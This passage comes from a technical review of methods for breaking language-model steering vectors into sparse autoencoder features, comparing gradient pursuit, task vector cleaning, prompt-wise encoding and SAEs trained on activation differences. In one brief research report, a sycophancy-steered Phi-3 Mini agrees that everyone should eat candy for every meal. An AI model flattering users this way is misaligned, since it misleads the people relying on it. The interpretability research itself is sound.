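Allowing negative coefficients is not enough if the SAE already has nearly opposite features. In the toy case, the scores are −5 and 4.1. Keeping only the −5 would give exactly the right answer, but keeping both would count the same component twice and produce a vector of length 8.7 instead of 5. An SAE trained with signed coefficients is less likely to learn such pairs, but other ambiguities can remain. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well with different sets of active features. They also prove that the decomposition is nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, the features that occur together are sufficiently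 distinct, and the data meet certain conditions.

The meaning of a negative coefficient is also unclear. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained another kind of signed SAE on two language models and had two AI judges compare the texts that made each feature positive with those that made it negative. Only 2 of the 135 features on which the judges agreed had sides that were recognisable opposites. The two sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for randomly paired features (65%). For AbsTopK, the figure was only slightly lower, at 59%. The judges agreed only moderately, but these results give no evidence that most features resemble the man–woman example.

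Even so, the two signs of one feature have opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative value, and compared the changes in the model's next-token predictions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite changes and −1 means identical ones, their features averaged 0.83. Nearly opposite pairs of features from a non-negative SAE, pushed in opposition, scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so the two pushes changed the predictions in similar ways. Adding feature 3517 may therefore not be equivalent to suppressing feature 14004, even though their directions are nearly opposite.

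Signed coefficients let an SAE represent a downward push, but they make that push harder to interpret. In a non-negative SAE, a difference of −5 between two prompts can only mean less of a feature. In a signed SAE, the coefficient might fall from 7 on the negative prompt to 2 on the positive one, which means less of whatever the feature's positive side represents. Or it might fall from 0 to −5, which means more of whatever the negative side represents, usually something unrelated to the positive side. The steering vector contains only the difference, so a researcher would have to check the coefficients on the original prompts to tell which had happened.

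## How else can a steering vector be broken into features, and how well does it work?

Direct decomposition goes wrong because the encoder adds a bias meant for ordinary activations and sets negative scores to zero. The dictionary of feature directions may still be useful if researchers can find the coefficients another way. Some have calculated them by optimisation, and others have encoded the positive and negative prompts separately and subtracted the results. A more drastic option is to train a new sparse autoencoder on activation differences.

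### Replacing the encoder

Finding a few dictionary entries that add up to a given vector is an old problem called sparse approximation. In the same Google DeepMind update as Conmy and Nanda's steering experiments, Lewis Smith solved it for SAE dictionaries with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. All the coefficients $c_i$ start at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the residual, which is the part of the vector that the features don't yet account for: $r = v - \sum_i c_i d_i$.
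2. Take the dot product of $r$ with every feature direction, and add the feature with the largest one to the active set $S$.
3. Adjust the coefficients of all the active features at once, each in proportion to its own dot product $g_i = d_i \cdot r$.
4. Replace any negative coefficient with zero.

The size of the adjustment in step 3 is the one that shortens the residual most:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \frac{u\cdot r}{u\cdot u}\,g_i \qquad\text{where}\qquad u = \sum_{i\in S} g_i d_i$$

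After $k$ rounds, at most $k$ features are active. Step 3 adjusts the earlier coefficients as well as the new one because feature directions overlap, so adding a feature changes the best coefficients for the others.

Gradient pursuit doesn't use an encoder, so it has no encoder bias. A vector of zeros gets no features, and doubling the length of $v$ doubles the coefficients. This solves the first of the two problems with direct decomposition, but Smith's version doesn't solve the second. The classical algorithm allows negative coefficients, but Smith ruled them out to match SAEs. In the earlier toy example, where the vector only suppresses one feature, Smith's version would give that feature 0 and its near-opposite 4.1, just as the encoder did. The classical version would correctly give the first feature −5. But the classical version wouldn't settle every case, because the choice between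 two nearly opposite features would depend on which fit slightly better.

Smith tested gradient pursuit on ordinary activations. With the same number of active features, its reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions better than the encoder's did. The two methods' results mostly matched for strongly active features but hardly at all for weakly active ones. Smith inspected a few features and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but left the question open.

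Gradient pursuit did worse on task vectors, which are averages of activations from prompts with worked examples. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* found that, for some tasks, roughly the first 30 features gradient pursuit picked were active on nearly any text. This may be because a task vector is an average, not a difference, so it keeps the default component. An algorithm that only minimizes the residual will start with the largest parts of the vector, whether or not they affect the task.

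The team therefore optimised the coefficients for performance on the task. They started with the coefficients from direct decomposition and adjusted them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(c) + \lambda\sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term is the model's prediction error on prompts without examples, after adding the vector rebuilt from $c$. The second term pushes unhelpful coefficients towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In Phi-3 Mini, this method reduced about 100 active features to between 8 and 15, many of them related to the task. The new vectors worked at least as well as the originals, but the method didn't work when it started from random coefficients.

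*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to three Gemma models and renamed it task vector cleaning. It removed 50–80% of the active features without weakening the effect on the task, and almost always outperformed gradient pursuit. Some of the remaining features are easy to interpret, such as one that is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. Used alone, most such features improved only one task or a few closely related ones.

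The loss function allows negative coefficients, but the decoder in the 2025 paper ignores any coefficient below the feature's threshold, so negative ones have no effect. This hardly matters for task vectors, since averaging non-negative coefficients can't produce a negative one. It would matter for a CAA vector, which is a difference, because subtraction can produce negative coefficients.

A more serious limitation for interpretation is that the method only starts from the original vector, then optimises for any sparse combination of features that does the task well. The 2024 post rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low, and a cleaned vector that outperforms the original can't be an exact description of it.

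### Do the methods agree?

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a case in which three methods found the same two features. The researchers ran gradient pursuit, limited to two features, on a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini that they had derived from model weights. Both features were related to refusal, one of them mainly to apologies. The researchers then encoded harmful and harmless texts separately, averaged the coefficients within each group and subtracted one average from the other. The top two features were the same. FISTA, another sparse approximation algorithm, also found them when tuned to return two.

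This agreement is reassuring because the methods used very different inputs, with one taking a single direction derived from weights and the other taking activations from many texts. But it covers only two features of one direction in one model, and agreement on the top features doesn't show that the methods would agree about which features a vector suppresses.

The same researchers had less success with sycophancy. This test is closer to the Oxford experiments because the steering vector was made from differences between multiple-choice answers, as in CAA. With the original vector, Phi-3 Mini agreed that everyone should eat candy for every meal. With a three-feature reconstruction, its answer began "Yes, I agree" but went on to state that this was not a good idea. None of the three features was clearly about flattery. One was active on answers, some of them wrong, the second on repeated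 phrases, and the third after the answer to a multiple-choice question. The reconstruction may have captured the format of the dataset better than the behaviour. For Gemma and Gemma 2, they found no sparse combination of features that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi propose a different remedy: run the SAE on each prompt's activation, and subtract the coefficients afterwards. This is the subtraction shown earlier for a single pair of prompts, in which the decoder's constant vector cancels. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives

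$$v = \sum_i \delta_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(f_{i,n}^+ - f_{i,n}^-\right) \qquad\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(e_n^+ - e_n^-\right)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the average change in feature $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between the two reconstruction errors.

This addresses both problems, because the encoder only receives ordinary activations and $\delta_i$ can be negative. It also gives a reason to choose between nearly opposite features, since the coefficients depend on which feature was active on the prompts. In the corrigibility example, the suppressed feature 14004 would get a negative coefficient, and its near-opposite, feature 3517, would get a coefficient near zero.

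The drawback, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi acknowledge, is that each pair involves two reconstructions and therefore two errors. Even modest errors can matter, because a steering vector is so much shorter than an activation. Suppose that activations have length 100, the errors have length 30 and the steering vector has length 20. If the errors on the two prompts are unrelated (at right angles), their difference has length

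$$\sqrt{30^2 + 30^2} \approx 42$$

which is more than twice the length of the steering vector. In practice, the prompts in a pair differ by one letter, so their errors probably have a lot in common and partly cancel. Averaging also helps. Over 290 pairs, purely random errors would shrink by a factor of about 17, from 42 to 2.5. But averaging can't remove an error that is the same for every pair, as might happen if the dictionary has no feature for part of the behaviour.

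Conmy and Nanda had already tried this approach on their wedding vector, with mixed results. They left out only the error term $\varepsilon$, so its loss must explain why the new vector performed worse at medium strengths. The errors therefore contained something useful for steering. Conmy and Nanda used only one pair of prompts, so they couldn't reduce the errors by averaging.

### Steering with feature differences

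Later researchers have used differences between encoded prompts to build steering methods. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify features that are active only on positive prompts and features that are active only on negative ones. While the model runs, they encode its activation, increase the features in the first group, set those in the second to zero, and decode the result.

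This method suppresses a feature by setting it to zero, which does nothing if the feature is already inactive. An ordinary steering vector subtracts the feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, which may then push the activation towards a nearly opposite feature. But the selection rule ignores features that are active on both types of prompt, even if they are much stronger on one.

He and colleagues compared their method with CAA on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using 200 prompts for each of three goals. The model refused 94% of harmful requests without steering, 99% with CAA and 100% with the new method. A truthfulness score rose from 0.867 to 0.947 with CAA and to 0.973 with the new method. The new method also caused fewer grammatical errors than CAA.

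Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, instead strengthen the features that best distinguish positive from negative examples. They score each feature by the absolute difference between its two averages, divided by the sum of its variances. They then multiply the top $k$ features by a factor $m$ in every example, decode, and add the SAE's original error back in. Since the error is back, the calculation reduces to

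$$v_{\text{new}} = v + (m-1)\sum_{i\in \text{top }k}\delta_i d_i$$

The new vector is the old one with extra weight on the selected features, including any with negative $\delta_i$. Features outside the top $k$ keep their original strength.

Zhao and colleagues report that this raised steering success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. But in their results for Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility rose only from 28% to 30%, which is one more success out of 50 prompts. They also tried values of $k$ from 50 to 50,000, but a list of thousands of features would be of little use as an explanation.

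Not all such methods keep the negative differences. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) adds up, with equal weights, the directions of the features with the largest positive differences. The resulting vector omits suppressed features, although the encoded texts would show which features those are. A baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps both the largest and the smallest differences, so it can include suppressed features.

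Better steering doesn't show that the features explain the original vector. If the original contains a confound that the new vector lacks, the new one may work better because of that difference. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi set a more suitable standard, that the vector rebuilt from features should have the same properties as the original. These properties should include its failures and side effects. They planned to explore this approach and develop metrics for comparing it with gradient pursuit and task-vector fine-tuning.

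### Training a new autoencoder on differences

If an SAE is trained on activation differences, they are no longer unusual inputs. The SAE can also have a separate feature for suppressing a concept, with a direction such as $-d_1$ and a positive coefficient.

In *SAE on activation differences*, a report on a two-week project, researchers ran the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same text and trained an SAE on the differences between their layer 13 activations. One feature seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. To test this, they joined the early layers of the base model to the later layers of the chat model and sampled 1,000 continuations of a short conversation. Without steering, 42% continued with "or concerns". Adding the feature reduced this to 2%. They described their findings as preliminary, and their method compares two models, whereas CAA compares two prompts.

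Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the idea to steering vectors in September 2026. They contrasted biomedical answers with general ones, and unsafe responses with safe ones. For each token in the positive texts, they found the most similar activation in a batch of negative texts and subtracted it from the token's activation. They then trained an SAE with only 16 features on these differences, with about 4 features active at a time. The decoder has no constant vector, so every reconstruction is a sum of feature directions with non-negative coefficients.

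To label a feature, they steered the model with it and asked a language model to describe how the responses changed. They then used language-model judges to discard features that were irrelevant to the dataset, hard to interpret or redundant. The remaining features included ones for cell signalling, medical treatment, hacking and explosives.

Hiramatsu and colleagues next measured how consistent each feature's effect was. They steered responses to 128 instructions, and a judge named the main concept that steering introduced into each response. The score is the average similarity between these concepts, so a vector that always introduces the same concept scores close to 1. The table compares the ordinary difference-in-means vector with the new features and two alternatives, with the number of surviving directions in brackets.

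| Dataset | Model and layer | Difference in means | SAE features | Singular vectors | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |
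| Unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.384 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.446 (4) | 0.230 (1) |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.373 (4) | 0.276 (2) |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | 0.385 (1) | none |

The SAE features were more consistent than the ordinary vector in seven of the eight settings. The exception was layer 13 of Qwen on the unsafe data, where the ordinary vector was already narrowly about cyberattacks. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the features were more consistent in that setting too, scoring 0.574 compared with 0.505 for the ordinary vector.

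Singular value decomposition is a standard method that finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the data. It scored higher than the SAE in five of the eight settings. It doesn't determine the sign of a direction, so Hiramatsu and colleagues tested both signs, which gave it 32 candidates to the SAE's 16. On the unsafe data, the SAE's features tended to be about specific harms, while many singular vectors were about safety precautions or legal compliance. Increasing the number of SAE features from 16 to 128 produced finer concepts and raised the number of surviving features from 7 to 33. With singular value decomposition, the number rose only from 7 to 11.

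The filtering also explains part of the improvement. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE features with randomly chosen activation differences, the ones that passed the filter beat the ordinary vector in five of seven settings. But only 13 random candidates passed, compared with 36 SAE features, so the SAE was much better at producing usable directions.

### Do non-negative coefficients still hide anything?

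Hiramatsu and colleagues also tested whether the features add up to the original vector, which the consistency scores don't measure. They passed each difference-in-means vector through the new SAE. Averaging had made these vectors much shorter than the individual differences used in training, so the length problem came back. After they scaled the vectors up to the typical length, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. Scaling makes more sense here than in the Oxford experiments because the training differences, like the steering vectors, lack most of the default component.

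This is good evidence that non-negative coefficients don't prevent the new SAE from representing the vector. But representing it took 9 to 14 of the SAE's 16 features, compared with about 4 for a typical training input.

Encoding the average can also hide features that cancel. Suppose half the pairs push an activation 5 units towards a concept and the other half push it 5 units away. The average push is zero, so neither direction appears in the decomposition of the average. Encoding each difference first and then averaging the coefficients would give each direction a coefficient of 2.5, which shows that the pairs push in opposite directions.

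Labels are another weak point. The consistency test is based on which concept steering introduced, so it may miss a feature whose main effect is to remove something. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges against. They caution that the features depend on the random seed, the data and the size of the dictionary, and that the method needs a lot of data. They sampled 8,192 prompt–response pairs from each dataset, while the Oxford corrigibility vector came from 290 pairs of prompts.

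### Has the Oxford result influenced later work?

Later practice fits the Oxford paper's conclusion, but there is little sign that the paper caused the change. Kharlapenko and colleagues state that applying an SAE directly to task vectors doesn't work because the vectors are out-of-distribution, but members of that team had suspected this before the Oxford preprint. Zhao and colleagues encode activations before subtracting them, and use the corrigibility dataset, but don't cite Mayne, Yang and Mahdi. Hiramatsu and colleagues train SAEs on activation differences and don't cite them either. They credit the approach to Joshi and co-authors, and justify it on the grounds that a difference-in-means steering vector is itself a difference between activations.
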